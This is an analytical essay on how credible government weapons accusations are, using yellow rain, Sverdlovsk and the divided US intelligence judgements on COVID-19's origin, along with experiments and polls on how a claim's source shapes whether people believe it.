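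The refusal of access looks much like the Soviet Union's refusals over Sverdlovsk, although the yellow rain charge was probably wrong and the Sverdlovsk charge was right. Laos was fighting a brutal campaign against the Hmong and had plenty to hide even if it had no toxins. The Soviet denial was also a poor guide to the truth. Soviet officials claimed that American defoliation in the Vietnam War had let elephant grass spread, that toxic moulds had grown on it, and that the wind had carried them to Laos and Cambodia. Western scientists found this far-fetched, and it made Moscow look guilty. Yet leading scientists found the Soviet explanation of Sverdlovsk plausible, even though the government was guilty in that case.

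The *Wall Street Journal* declared in February 1984 that "among men of affairs the 'yellow rain' debate is closed". Supporters of the charge often relied on the government's account. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War*, for example, treated Haig's report of clean control samples as showing that a natural source was highly unlikely. Scientific journals, however, became more doubtful as the failed tests accumulated. Officials then put more weight on secret evidence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute replied in its 1986 yearbook that it would be wrong to pay any attention to claims of secret evidence. That was too strict, because such claims can carry some weight when the people making them have a good record, although these officials' public evidence was repeatedly failing tests.

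### The charge was never withdrawn

The agencies had found it easy to build on the charge. In February 1983 Hans Heymann, a senior intelligence officer, sent his superiors an update of the 1982 estimate. He acknowledged in *Draft Memorandum to Holders of SNIE 11/50/37-82* that the update did "not break any important new ground", although by then the government knew about the pollen. By September the agencies were studying what the weapons meant for American security in a new estimate, the CIA's *Implications of Soviet Use of Chemical and Toxin Weapons* (1983), whose title presented Soviet use as settled.

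Reagan's reports to Congress on Soviet treaty compliance repeated the accusation from 1984 to 1987, after the army's negative results and the American team's doubts. Gates's remark in 1991 concerned only Afghanistan. Tucker in 2001, Meselson and Robinson in 2008, and Distillations in 2018 found no retraction of the charge about Southeast Asia. Meselson had urged the government in 1986 to admit the mistake, arguing that people abroad would respect it as one of the few governments able to do so. Correcting errors also gives outsiders a reason to believe the charges a government has not withdrawn.

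### The burden of proof

Tucker argued that investigators of later accusations should agree on forensic methods beforehand, reach the site quickly and work independently of officials with a stake in the answer. He thought a government making so serious a charge should also be ready to support it with hard evidence, even if that compromised some of its sources and methods. He added that since the interviews and samples had both failed as evidence of yellow rain, anyone who still claimed to have secret proof had the burden of producing it.

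He also proposed that the standard of proof depend on what the accuser wants. A government should only need to show that a violation is more likely than not to voice concern or ask for an inspection, but it should come close to the standard of a criminal trial to persuade others to impose sanctions.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that "the world is not a courtroom" and that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. He thought the evidence, though perhaps not enough to convict Moscow, justified speaking out in the hope of stopping the attacks. He also warned that violators will never be punished if governments always demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992) describes the dilemma as a statistical trade-off in which a stricter standard condemns fewer innocent states but lets more violators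 escape, so no standard can minimise both errors at once.

The two men disagree less than they appear to, because how probable an attack must be before acting depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose that staying silent about a real attack does four times as much harm as voicing a false concern. Speaking out is then the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 5. If wrongly imposing sanctions does four times as much harm as wrongly withholding them, imposing them is the better choice only when the probability is above 4 in 5. Feith's argument works well for deciding whether to speak out.

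But this is a poor defence of what Haig did. He announced physical evidence on the strength of one test that nobody had repeated, rather than voicing a concern and asking for help in checking it. Repeating the test need not have delayed a humanitarian protest, since the Carter administration had already protested without mentioning toxins. Tucker adds that some uncertainty is tolerable when it remains after careful work, but not when it comes from carelessness.

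### The damage to the Sverdlovsk claim

The same government had accused Moscow of breaking the same convention in both cases, so doubts about one charge led to doubts about the other. In July 1986 Meselson told Arms Control Today that the government's handling of yellow rain "raises questions about its other noncompliance charges". He called the case for a military origin of the Sverdlovsk outbreak "unconvincing" and said a natural outbreak was at least as plausible. He also said that there had been no substantiated violations of the 1972 convention. He was right about yellow rain, but the Sverdlovsk outbreak did come from a military laboratory.

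Officials had said that secret intelligence confirmed yellow rain, so outsiders had good reason to give less weight to the unpublished satellite images and intercepts from Sverdlovsk. But they would have been wrong to treat the failed charge as support for the tainted-meat story.

Crocker later made the opposite mistake. In his oral history, he took Meselson's error about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which turned out to be enormous, as a reason to trust the yellow rain findings. The programme's size does make it somewhat more plausible that Moscow would have used a toxin. But Meselson and Robinson found no evidence that the programme had ever worked on trichothecenes, and its size doesn't explain why more than 80 samples tested negative in the army's own laboratory.

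## What have intelligence agencies concluded about COVID-19's origin, and why do they differ?

American intelligence agencies have published their disagreement over COVID-19's origin, whereas on yellow rain they gave a single confident verdict that later tests undermined. The first known cluster of cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with live-animal markets and a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By January 2025 three American agencies thought a research-related incident was the more likely cause. Four others favoured natural contact with an infected animal, as did the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments. Overall, the agencies judged both explanations plausible.

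### Judgements from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 President Joe Biden asked U.S. intelligence agencies for a 90-day review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, released the main findings on 27 August and a longer version on 29 October (ODNI, 2021). In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon and that its officials probably had not known about it before the outbreak. Most also judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. The first two findings cleared a rival of the worst charges against it. They deserve more weight than an accusation would, because a government determined to accuse China regardless of the evidence would have been unlikely to publish them.

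The agencies split over how the first person caught the virus. After Congress ordered more disclosure, ODNI (2023) identified some of the agencies on each side but left out their confidence levels, which rate the evidence behind each judgement. The most recent full account is a National Intelligence Council memo dated 17 January 2025. The nonprofit newsroom U.S. Right to Know obtained it through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* in June 2026. In November the government released a copy with fewer redactions, and Justin Hart, who argues for a laboratory origin in his newsletter *Rational Ground*, quoted the newly visible passages.

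| Body | August 2021 | June 2023 (no confidence levels given) | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | Research-related incident, moderate confidence |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory | Research-related incident, low confidence |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Research-related incident, low confidence |
| National Intelligence Council | Animal, low confidence | Animal | Animal, confidence not public |
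| Four unnamed agencies | Animal, low confidence | Animal | Animal, confidence not public |
| One other unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Not public |

The agencies were not named in 2021. Later disclosures identify the FBI as the agency with moderate confidence, and the numbers on each side imply that the Department of Energy and the CIA were among the three that had not decided. Redactions left gaps in the right-hand column. The Council wrote in the memo that two agencies had changed some of their confidence levels "because of new reporting", but the public version does not identify the agencies or the reporting.

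The phrase "research-related incident" covers more than newspaper readers are likely to imagine when they see "lab leak." The agencies count an infection that a researcher catches while collecting samples from animals as a laboratory-associated incident, even if it happens in a cave far from any laboratory. The Council explained in a footnote that the new wording was for clarity and that the FBI had not changed its view.

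The CIA changed its position without new intelligence, according to Klepper (2025) in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*. William Burns, the CIA director under Biden, had asked for the review, and the memo recording its result was written three days before Donald Trump returned to office. John Ratcliffe, Trump's choice as director, released the finding two days after taking over. So the new administration decided to publish the judgement and chose the timing, but the CIA had already reached it.

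### Why agencies with the same reporting disagree

In June 2021 analysts from across the agencies spent two days comparing each intelligence report with each explanation. They found that most reports fitted both explanations, and they did not find the few exceptions credible. In Bayesian terms, the credible reporting had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the agencies' conclusions depended heavily on what they had thought likely before reading it.

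Suppose one agency begins with a 30% probability of a research accident and another begins with 60%. Both then read a file that is 1.2 times as likely to exist if there was an accident than if there wasn't. The first agency ends at 34% and the second at 64%, so they publish opposite conclusions even though they agree on the evidence. The file would have to be more than about 2.3 times as likely to exist if there was an accident to bring the first agency above 50%.

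The agencies had reasonable grounds for their different starting points. Those that favoured an animal origin started from how new diseases usually begin. They noted that earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had come from animals, and that far more hunters, farmers and traders than laboratory workers come into contact with wild animals. Those that favoured an accident gave more weight to the risks of coronavirus research and to the institute's safety practices. They considered how often a new disease begins in a city where scientists are studying related viruses.

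The agencies also interpreted the same conduct differently. The institute's scientists began working on the new virus only after the outbreak was under way, which suggested to some analysts that they had not encountered it before. But they would have behaved the same way if a researcher with a mild infection, or none of the usual symptoms, had carried the virus into the city without anyone at the institute noticing. Their late start is fairly good evidence against an accident they knew about, but much weaker evidence against an unnoticed one.

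Reports that several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 have drawn a lot of public attention. ODNI found that their symptoms resembled colds or allergies, that some had confirmed cases of other illnesses, and that there was no sign any had gone to hospital with COVID-like symptoms. Coughs are common at any large workplace in autumn, and the agencies judged that these illnesses neither supported nor refuted either explanation.

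The published labels may exaggerate the disagreement. An agency that thinks an accident 48% likely and another that thinks it 52% likely can appear in opposite columns of the table, although they hardly disagree. In 2021 the undecided agencies contained analysts who favoured each explanation and others who thought the two equally likely. The agencies also shared most of their reporting, so their conclusions can't be counted as independent votes. The FBI and the Department of Energy, however, reached the same answer for different reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether those reasons reinforce each other or conflict, because neither agency has fully published its reasoning.

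### The missing virus

The most useful missing fact is whether a Chinese laboratory held the virus, or a close relative of it, before the outbreak. An intelligence officer wrote in an October 2023 memo, which Hart quotes, that information showing that one did "would be a significant factor supporting laboratory origin". The agencies define a close relative as a virus more than 99% similar to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The SARS-CoV-2 genome is about 30,000 letters long, so a close relative would differ from it in fewer than about 300 places.

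The institute found a bat virus called RaTG13 in samples it collected in 2013, but that virus's genome is only 96.2% similar to that of SARS-CoV-2, a difference of roughly 1,100 letters. The closest known relative, BANAL-52, is 96.8% similar. Both are too different to be the direct ancestor. In 2023 ODNI had no indication that the institute had held a closer virus before the pandemic, and no direct evidence of an accident there that could have caused the pandemic.

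The weight this absence deserves depends on how likely the agencies were to find such a virus if it existed. Suppose they had a 30% chance of finding good evidence of the virus in a laboratory by now if the pandemic began there, and a 1% chance of mistakenly thinking they had found it if the pandemic began with an animal. Finding the evidence would then multiply the odds of a laboratory origin by 30, while not finding it multiplies them by about 0.7, which would lower a starting estimate of 50% to 41%.

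Some evidence suggests that the chance of discovery was low. The institute collected eight other coronaviruses in 2015 from the same mine as RaTG13 but did not fully disclose them until 2021. American agencies were also not looking very hard. According to Hart, the Council wrote in the October 2023 memo that it had "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list. The Department of Energy, one of the agencies that favoured an accident as the explanation, had no authority to collect intelligence on the question and relied on others to do so.

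The corresponding evidence for an animal origin would be an infected animal from late 2019, or details linking the first patients to the wildlife trade. That evidence may no longer exist, since traders slaughter and sell farmed animals quickly. Blood from the institute's staff may be easier to find. The agencies believe that the institute keeps blood samples and health records for all its laboratory workers, and that Chinese security officials took more samples in early 2020. The institute told the World Health Organization (WHO) that every antibody test was negative. Outside scientists could check this claim themselves if they could test stored samples with a documented chain of custody. Samples from before December 2019 would be the most useful, because a researcher who tested positive in early 2020 could have caught the virus from anyone in Wuhan.

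### The scientific evidence

The scientific case for an animal origin relies on where the early cases were and what the markets sold. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, an Arabic-language article from August 2026, summarises studies in the journal *Science* that placed the early centre of the outbreak at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. Researchers identified two early lineages of the virus and linked them to at least two separate jumps from animals to people, which would be easier to explain by infected animals at a market than by one accident. Wuhan's markets sold live raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, and swabs from stalls at Huanan later found raccoon dog genetic material alongside the virus. This shows that raccoon dogs were at the market but not that they were infected. Early investigators also counted cases partly by their link to the market,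 so they may have missed patients elsewhere. The WHO accepts that the market helped to spread the disease but has been unable to show that the first person caught it there.

The case for a research accident relies on the institute's location and work. Bats in Yunnan, a province far from Wuhan, carry close relatives of the virus, and the institute's researchers collected samples there. They had combined parts of different SARS-like coronaviruses, and as of January 2019 they were doing experiments with such viruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. In 2018 an American group, EcoHealth Alliance, asked a Pentagon research agency to fund DEFUSE, a project with the Wuhan institute as a partner. The proposal included adding a cleavage site, a feature that helps viruses infect cells, to bat coronaviruses. Unlike its nearest known relatives, SARS-CoV-2 has such a site. But the agency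 rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the partners did the work anyway. Similar sites occur naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses, and the 2021 assessment described how the virus could have acquired one by exchanging genetic material with another virus.

Two early government studies also treated an accident as a serious possibility. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department laboratory, wrote in May 2020 that the Wuhan institute had the conditions needed for a laboratory origin, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. A month later, Defense Intelligence Agency scientists called it plausible that someone had engineered the virus and that it had escaped. These studies are a good reason to reject the claim that an accident was impossible, but they do not show how probable one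 was.

In June 2025 the WHO's scientific advisory group leaned towards an animal origin and noted that China still had not shared data it had requested. Hart reports this finding although it runs against his own view. The group does not answer to the US or Chinese government, so it is better placed than either to judge, but it could not complete an independent investigation without China's data. Its view is therefore some evidence for an animal origin, but it could easily change if the missing records became available.

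### From "low confidence" to "true origins"

Officials have often presented these judgements with much less doubt than the analysts expressed. In 2025 a CIA spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the agency considered a research-related origin "more likely than a natural origin", without mentioning its low confidence. That April the White House published a page, *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19* (2025), that presented a laboratory origin as fact. According to Al Jazeera, the page contained no new research and mostly repeated the findings of a House of Representatives subcommittee, which had concluded in December 2024 only that the virus most likely came from a laboratory.

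The White House also cited the researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019, although the intelligence agencies had already judged that their illnesses favoured neither explanation. It argued that all human cases descended from a single introduction, but did not settle the dispute over the studies that found at least two.

The difference was starkest in June 2026. On 16 June, ODNI sent U.S. Right to Know the memo showing that the agencies were still divided, with a covering letter (ODNI, 2026). Two days later, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released 67 other documents under the headline of ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The headline presents a laboratory origin and an American role in funding the research as established, but the agencies had issued no new consensus, as the South Asian Herald noted.

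Redactions added to the confusion. In the June copy of the memo, officials left visible the sentence in which the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy, but blacked out the next one: "CIA has low confidence in this judgment." The agency had already made its low confidence public in January 2025, so the redaction protected no secret. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every redaction covers decisive evidence. In November 2026 James Erdman, a retired CIA officer who had helped review the records, also disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports Erdman's view that the intelligence reports remained readable after redaction.

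People on the other side overstated their case too. In March 2020, *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* argued that the virus was not a laboratory construct. In response, a senior American biosecurity official wrote that "we have our answer", according to Erdman. But an argument against engineering could not rule out a laboratory accident, because a natural virus that researchers had collected could also have escaped.

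### The charges of politicised analysis

Erdman made the most detailed charge that officials had suppressed evidence of an accident. He had worked on a task force that Gabbard created, and he testified under subpoena to a Senate committee on 13 May 2026. Paul and Johnson (2026), the Republican senators who lead the committee and its investigations panel, sent his written testimony to the CIA's director the next day.

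Erdman described a CIA team of ten analysts, seven of them technical specialists, who re-examined the question in 2022 and 2023. He said eight of the ten favoured an accident with low confidence when the team submitted its draft. Managers told them to reconsider in light of a new report. By March 2023 six of the seven specialists still favoured an accident, but managers with no expertise in the subject rewrote the conclusion to say that the agency might never know the precise origin. The file does not show who changed the draft at 1.53 a.m. Two analysts complained to the CIA's ombudsman. Erdman also said managers later retaliated against those who had favoured an accident.

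The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater", according to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*. That describes the senators' motives but leaves open whether managers rewrote the draft. Erdman had political commitments too, having co-founded a group that opposed vaccine mandates and criticised Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease official during the pandemic. He also learned part of the story from other whistleblowers. But he described drafts, emails and complaints that an inspector could examine, so outsiders need not judge his account by his politics.

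Even if Erdman is right about everything, the suppressed judgement was weak. Most of the analysts who favoured an accident did so with low confidence, the position the CIA published in 2025. Managers may have broken the agency's rules by overruling its specialists, and if so they misled policymakers about what those specialists thought. By his account, however, they did not hide proof of an accident. He told the hearing that he had found no "smoking gun" showing a plan for a cover-up.

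He criticised the National Intelligence Council more generally. It favoured an animal origin because five of the six officials in the responsible office voted for that view, and his task force found no other record of the reasoning. An outsider who assumed the Council had weighed all the agencies' views would have given its judgement too much weight. He also said that the CIA moved from favouring an accident to having no agreed view between 12 and 17 August 2021, just before the review ended, and that he could not find out why because the agency withheld documents. In his view, the later change towards an accident also came from managers, who told analysts in November 2024 that they had to choose a side.

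Gabbard went further than Erdman, accusing Fauci of manipulating the intelligence assessments and lying to Congress about his contacts with the agencies. Fauci had led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which helped fund coronavirus research in Wuhan. He has denied wrongdoing and rejected the claim that American funding caused the pandemic.

Gabbard's documents support less than she claimed. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, found that they show Fauci taking part in an expert meeting in February 2020, receiving an intelligence briefing in June 2021 and recommending scientists for the agencies to consult. They do not show him steering an assessment. Erdman conceded much the same at the hearing, saying of Fauci's suggestions, "It's not like he's saying you will go talk to them" (The Washington Times, 2026). Emails from July 2021, released by ODNI (2026),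 show that officials decided against using Fauci as an outside reviewer because they feared he would appear to have a conflict of interest (Fox News, *Tulsi Gabbard’s claims about US funding biolabs worldwide draw response*). Their willingness to exclude him suggests that he did not control the process.

Part of the charge is still fair. The scientists he recommended included people who had already argued their position in *The Proximal Origin*, and some had received money from his institute. Their advice was therefore not independent support for the paper's argument.

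Whether Fauci misled Congress is a separate question from whether he influenced the analysts, and it has no bearing on where the virus came from. According to Business Today (2026), a House subcommittee asked him in 2024 whether he had spoken to intelligence agencies about viral research, and he answered under oath, "not to my knowledge about COVID". That answer is hard to reconcile with the June 2021 briefing, unless he had forgotten the briefing or understood the question more narrowly.

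Erdman accuses managers of changing the analysis, while Lawfare accuses Gabbard of claiming more than her documents prove. Both could be right, because the charges concern different acts. A listener could reasonably discount both the Council's 2021 preference for an animal origin and the 2026 headline. That would leave the scientific evidence and a set of intelligence judgements that most of the analysts thought were weakly supported.

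### China's denials and counter-charges

China has consistently denied that the virus came from the institute. Al Jazeera's *CIA says ‘more likely’ COVID-19 originated from a lab* reports that in January 2025 its foreign ministry called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", repeating the conclusion of a 2021 joint study by the WHO and China. That study only weakly supports the denial because the WHO team depended on its hosts, as Needham's commission did in Korea, and Beijing limited the team's access to sites. In July 2021 China also rejected a WHO plan to study laboratories in the country.

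China's refusals look suspicious, but they are weaker evidence of an accident than the Soviet refusals over Sverdlovsk in the late 1980s. The U.S. Intelligence Community thought that China's leaders were unsure where an inquiry might lead and were frustrated by foreign pressure. A government in that position might refuse an inquiry whether or not an accident had happened. If the agencies are right that Chinese officials had no foreknowledge of the virus, they could not have been concealing an accident at the start. They could still have hidden records later, either because they had discovered an accident or because they were afraid of what the records might show. So far, only the withholding of data is well documented.

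China also blamed others. Some officials suggested that imported frozen food had brought the virus to Wuhan, which the American agencies considered extremely unlikely. Others called for an inquiry into Fort Detrick, the laboratory that the KGB had blamed for AIDS. In 2021 Fu Cong, a senior foreign ministry official, warned that if the Americans "baselessly accuse China", they should expect a counterattack. He came close to saying that China's accusation depended on what Washington said rather than on evidence about Fort Detrick. An accusation made in retaliation, like the Soviet Union's habitual ones, gives outsiders almost no information about whether it is true.

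In a white paper in April 2025, the Chinese government said that the virus might have appeared in the United States before the Wuhan outbreak, and called for an investigation there. American analysts had already reviewed studies that claimed to find early traces of the virus outside China, and thought several had technical flaws. They accepted that a traveller might have caught the virus elsewhere and carried it to Wuhan. That possibility leaves the location of the first infection uncertain, but it does not specifically support the accusation against Fort Detrick.

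### How other governments responded

Allied governments were more willing to criticise China's secrecy than to endorse the accusation. In March 2021 the United States and 13 others, including Britain, Japan and Australia, said in a joint statement that the WHO study had suffered long delays and lacked full access to original data and samples. The signatories took no position on how the pandemic began. They could all see the lack of access for themselves, but endorsing a cause would have meant relying on intelligence that even the American agencies disagreed about.

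In March 2025 the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95% in 2020. That estimate is far more definite than anything the American agencies have published, though it is a probability rather than a confidence level.

The German government kept the BND's assessment to itself for about five years, and outsiders could have mistaken its silence for doubt. The government gained no publicity from an undisclosed assessment, so its political motives are a weaker reason to discount the BND's conclusion than they would be for a public accusation. But the BND has not published its evidence, and outsiders can't tell how far it relied on the same sources as the Americans.

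## What do experiments and polls show about belief in a rival's claims?

Most people will never see the intelligence behind an accusation, so their opinion of the accuser can determine whether they believe it. Psychologists can measure this influence by giving two groups the same text attributed to different sources. Pollsters have less control, but they can track whether belief in a real accusation changes with the evidence or with who is making it.

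### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles, each with its supposed source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic-powered submarine. Its named source was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, for some students and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, for others. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against 1% for *Pravda*.

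The experimenters measured the share of students who moved towards an article's position, minus the share who moved away from it. For the submarine article, this net change was 36% among the 25 students who saw Oppenheimer's name and zero among the 36 who saw *Pravda*'s. Across all four topics, it was 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. Yet students learned about as many facts from both kinds of source, and *Pravda*'s readers scored slightly higher on the submarine quiz, so they had understood the article without accepting its conclusion.

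Four weeks later most of the difference had disappeared. The net change on submarines had fallen to 20% for Oppenheimer and risen to about 14% for *Pravda*. Each figure amounts to five students, so the submarine result alone is weak evidence. But the average over the four topics followed the same pattern, at about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed gain by a distrusted source the "sleeper effect".

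Hovland and Weiss's explanation was that people stop connecting a claim with its source faster than they forget the claim. Among students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, the share who could name it fell from 93% to 55%. But there were too few students to check whether those who forgot the source were the ones who changed their minds.

If the explanation is right, discounting a claim protects people only while they remember its source. A reader who dismissed the Soviet story about AIDS and Fort Detrick in 1986 might have half believed it a year later, after forgetting that it came from a Soviet outlet. An accusation such as the one about Sverdlovsk should be less prone to this, because people knew it as the American charge. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where people think of a claim and its source together.

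The students' first reaction was not necessarily biased, since Oppenheimer knew a great deal about atomic energy and it made sense to give his opinion more weight than an unsigned article in a party newspaper. The experiment also had no neutral source for comparison, so it cannot show whether students gave *Pravda* less weight than they would give a neutral source or gave Oppenheimer more.

### When an adversary makes the offer

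People also tend to rate a proposal lower when they think an adversary wrote it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested this with Israeli-Palestinian peace plans. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli government plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

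The second study also divided Jewish respondents by their politics. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the day was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks were thus suspicious of their own government's plan. The third study examined how much people's reading of the same terms depended on who had proposed them.

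These findings apply only partly to factual accusations, such as Washington's claim that spores escaped from Compound 19, because the truth of an accusation does not depend on what the accuser wants. The value of a peace plan does depend on the intentions of the people offering it, and an opponent's enthusiasm can be a fair warning that the terms favour the opponent.

The part about interpretation may apply better to accusations, because they also contain terms that people can read in different ways. A listener who distrusts the American government may take "research-related incident" as a euphemism for a weapons accident, or as a phrase designed to make a scientist's infection in a cave sound worse. However, the respondents in these studies belonged to the two sides of the conflict, so they resemble the publics of an accusing and an accused state more than they resemble a neutral one.

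### Who vouches for an attribution

Survey experiments on cyberattacks are a closer parallel, because after an attack a government has to persuade people that it knows who was responsible, usually without publishing much of its evidence.

*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022) describes two experiments on how Americans judge such claims. One compared responses to evaluations by American intelligence agencies and by independent experts. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, responding much more favourably to the independent experts. Because the agencies were American, hostility to a foreign rival cannot explain the preference. The preference may be reasonable, because outside experts usually have less to gain from the accusation, although they also see less of the intelligence.

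This finding favours an accuser that can let independent experts examine its evidence, but experts do not always endorse a claim. When the American government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, security specialists were sceptical until more evidence came out. The experiment measured how much an expert's endorsement helps, not how hard it is to get one.

The other experiment linked the claim about who was responsible to a proposal for punishing them. Respondents, whatever their party, again reacted similarly to endorsements from independent observers. But Democrats seem to have answered strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by then-President Donald Trump. The paper concludes that much of the apparent partisan disagreement is "cheerleading", meaning that people use survey answers to show which side they are on. Someone who tells a pollster that an accusation is false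 may therefore mean only that they dislike the accuser or oppose what it wants to do next.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) used a discrete-choice experiment, in which 2,025 American respondents chose between options whose features the researchers varied. The less certain it was who had carried out a cyberattack, the less respondents supported economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Ryan Shandler and his colleagues were looking for a "certainty threshold", or how sure the authorities must be about the culprit to win public support for a response.

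When the evidence was uncertain, respondents were more likely to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

That could be double counting, because investigators have presumably already allowed for the rivalry when they say how sure they are. But respondents might have thought that wrongly punishing an ally would do more harm than wrongly punishing a rival. If so, they could reasonably demand more certainty before acting against the ally. Support for retaliation depends both on what respondents believe happened and on how harmful they think each error would be, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

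Timing may also matter. *Responding to uncertainty* reports a survey experiment on cyberattacks and physical attacks, and argues that public support for retaliation depends most on how covert the attack was, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it comes, and less on the type of weapon or the damage. The US government first asked Moscow about Sverdlovsk almost a year after the outbreak, by which time it had to explain both the event and its own delay.

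All these experiments concern attacks, whereas a concealed accident may mainly harm the country that hides it. People who imagine an attack on their own country may also be angry enough to decide quickly who did it. A neutral public reading about an accident in another country's laboratory would have less reason to be angry and perhaps less reason to care.

### Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2013

Belief and willingness to act are also hard to separate in the best-known case of a discredited accusation. The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by saying that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. American-led inspectors later found no stockpiles. In August 2013, the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and both governments blamed the Syrian army. The House of Commons then voted 285 to 272 against the British government's motion on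 military action. Prime Minister David Cameron had acknowledged in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

The vote shows that a government could no longer count on support for acting on such a charge, but not how much the Iraq war had reduced belief in the charge. The war gave people a reason to distrust intelligence on weapons and a separate reason to fear another long war, so a member of parliament could be certain that Syria had used sarin and still vote against the motion.

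An experiment could separate these effects by reminding one group of respondents of the missing Iraqi weapons, a second of the cost of the occupation, and a third of neither. Researchers would then ask everyone, in separate questions, whether the new accusation was true and what their government should do about it. If only the first group was less likely than the third to believe the accusation, the accuser's record would be the likely reason.

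In the Syrian case, United Nations inspectors confirmed in September 2013 that someone had used sarin, although they had no mandate to say who. After that, distrust of Washington could still affect whom people blamed, but it was no longer a reason to doubt that the attack had happened.

### American opinion on COVID-19's origin

Pollsters have tracked belief in the accusation about COVID-19 through three American presidencies. In March 2020, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 43% of Americans thought the virus arose naturally and 29% thought someone had made it in a laboratory. Most of that 29% thought it was made deliberately, and only 6% of all adults thought it was made by accident.

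Two months later, after Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had publicly blamed a Chinese laboratory, the polling company YouGov found that 49% of Americans believed the virus came from a laboratory in China. The two results are not directly comparable, because YouGov's question covered a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory and Pew's did not. YouGov has since given the May 2020 figure as 54%. By either figure, about half the public accepted the accusation before any American intelligence agency publicly endorsed it.

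In 2021 YouGov found that 58% of Americans believed the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, including 43% of Democrats, up from 33% a year earlier. A Politico-Harvard poll of 1,009 adults in late June found an even smaller difference between the parties. The Week's *Poll* reports that 52% of those adults chose a laboratory as the source and 28% chose an infected animal. Robert Blendon of Harvard, who designed the survey, had expected Democrats to reject an idea that Trump had promoted. In the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*, he linked their answers to President Biden's decision to order an intelligence review.

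If Blendon is right, many Democrats responded to a change in who was taking the accusation seriously. They could have had a reason beyond loyalty, since Biden had less to gain than Trump from a theory associated with Trump, so his interest in it was more informative. But Biden had only ordered a review, and most of the agencies that took a position in it leaned towards an animal origin. Reports of sick researchers at the Wuhan institute were also in the news that spring, and people may have thought them stronger evidence than the agencies later did.

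Belief was higher still in March 2023, when YouGov (2023) polled 1,500 adults just after the news that the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. Similar shares had believed in a laboratory origin before that news, so the department's judgement seems to have changed few minds. It was sensible not to be swayed by a low-confidence judgement, though many respondents may have already made up their minds.

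The table gives the share who thought the virus came from a laboratory. The wording varied between pollsters.

| Date | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | YouGov | 49% | 33% | Not given |
| 2021 | YouGov | 58% | 43% | 77% |
| June 2021 | Politico-Harvard | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| March 2023 | YouGov | 66% | 53% | 85% |
| May 2025 | Economist/YouGov | 57% | Not given | Not given |

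The last row is evidence that the public doesn't simply follow its government. By May 2025 the CIA had joined the agencies favouring a research-related incident, and the White House had declared a laboratory the true origin. Yet belief was nine points lower than in 2023, a fall too large for sampling error alone to explain. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported that 60% of the 1,660 people in that poll had little or no trust in the government's statements on the subject.

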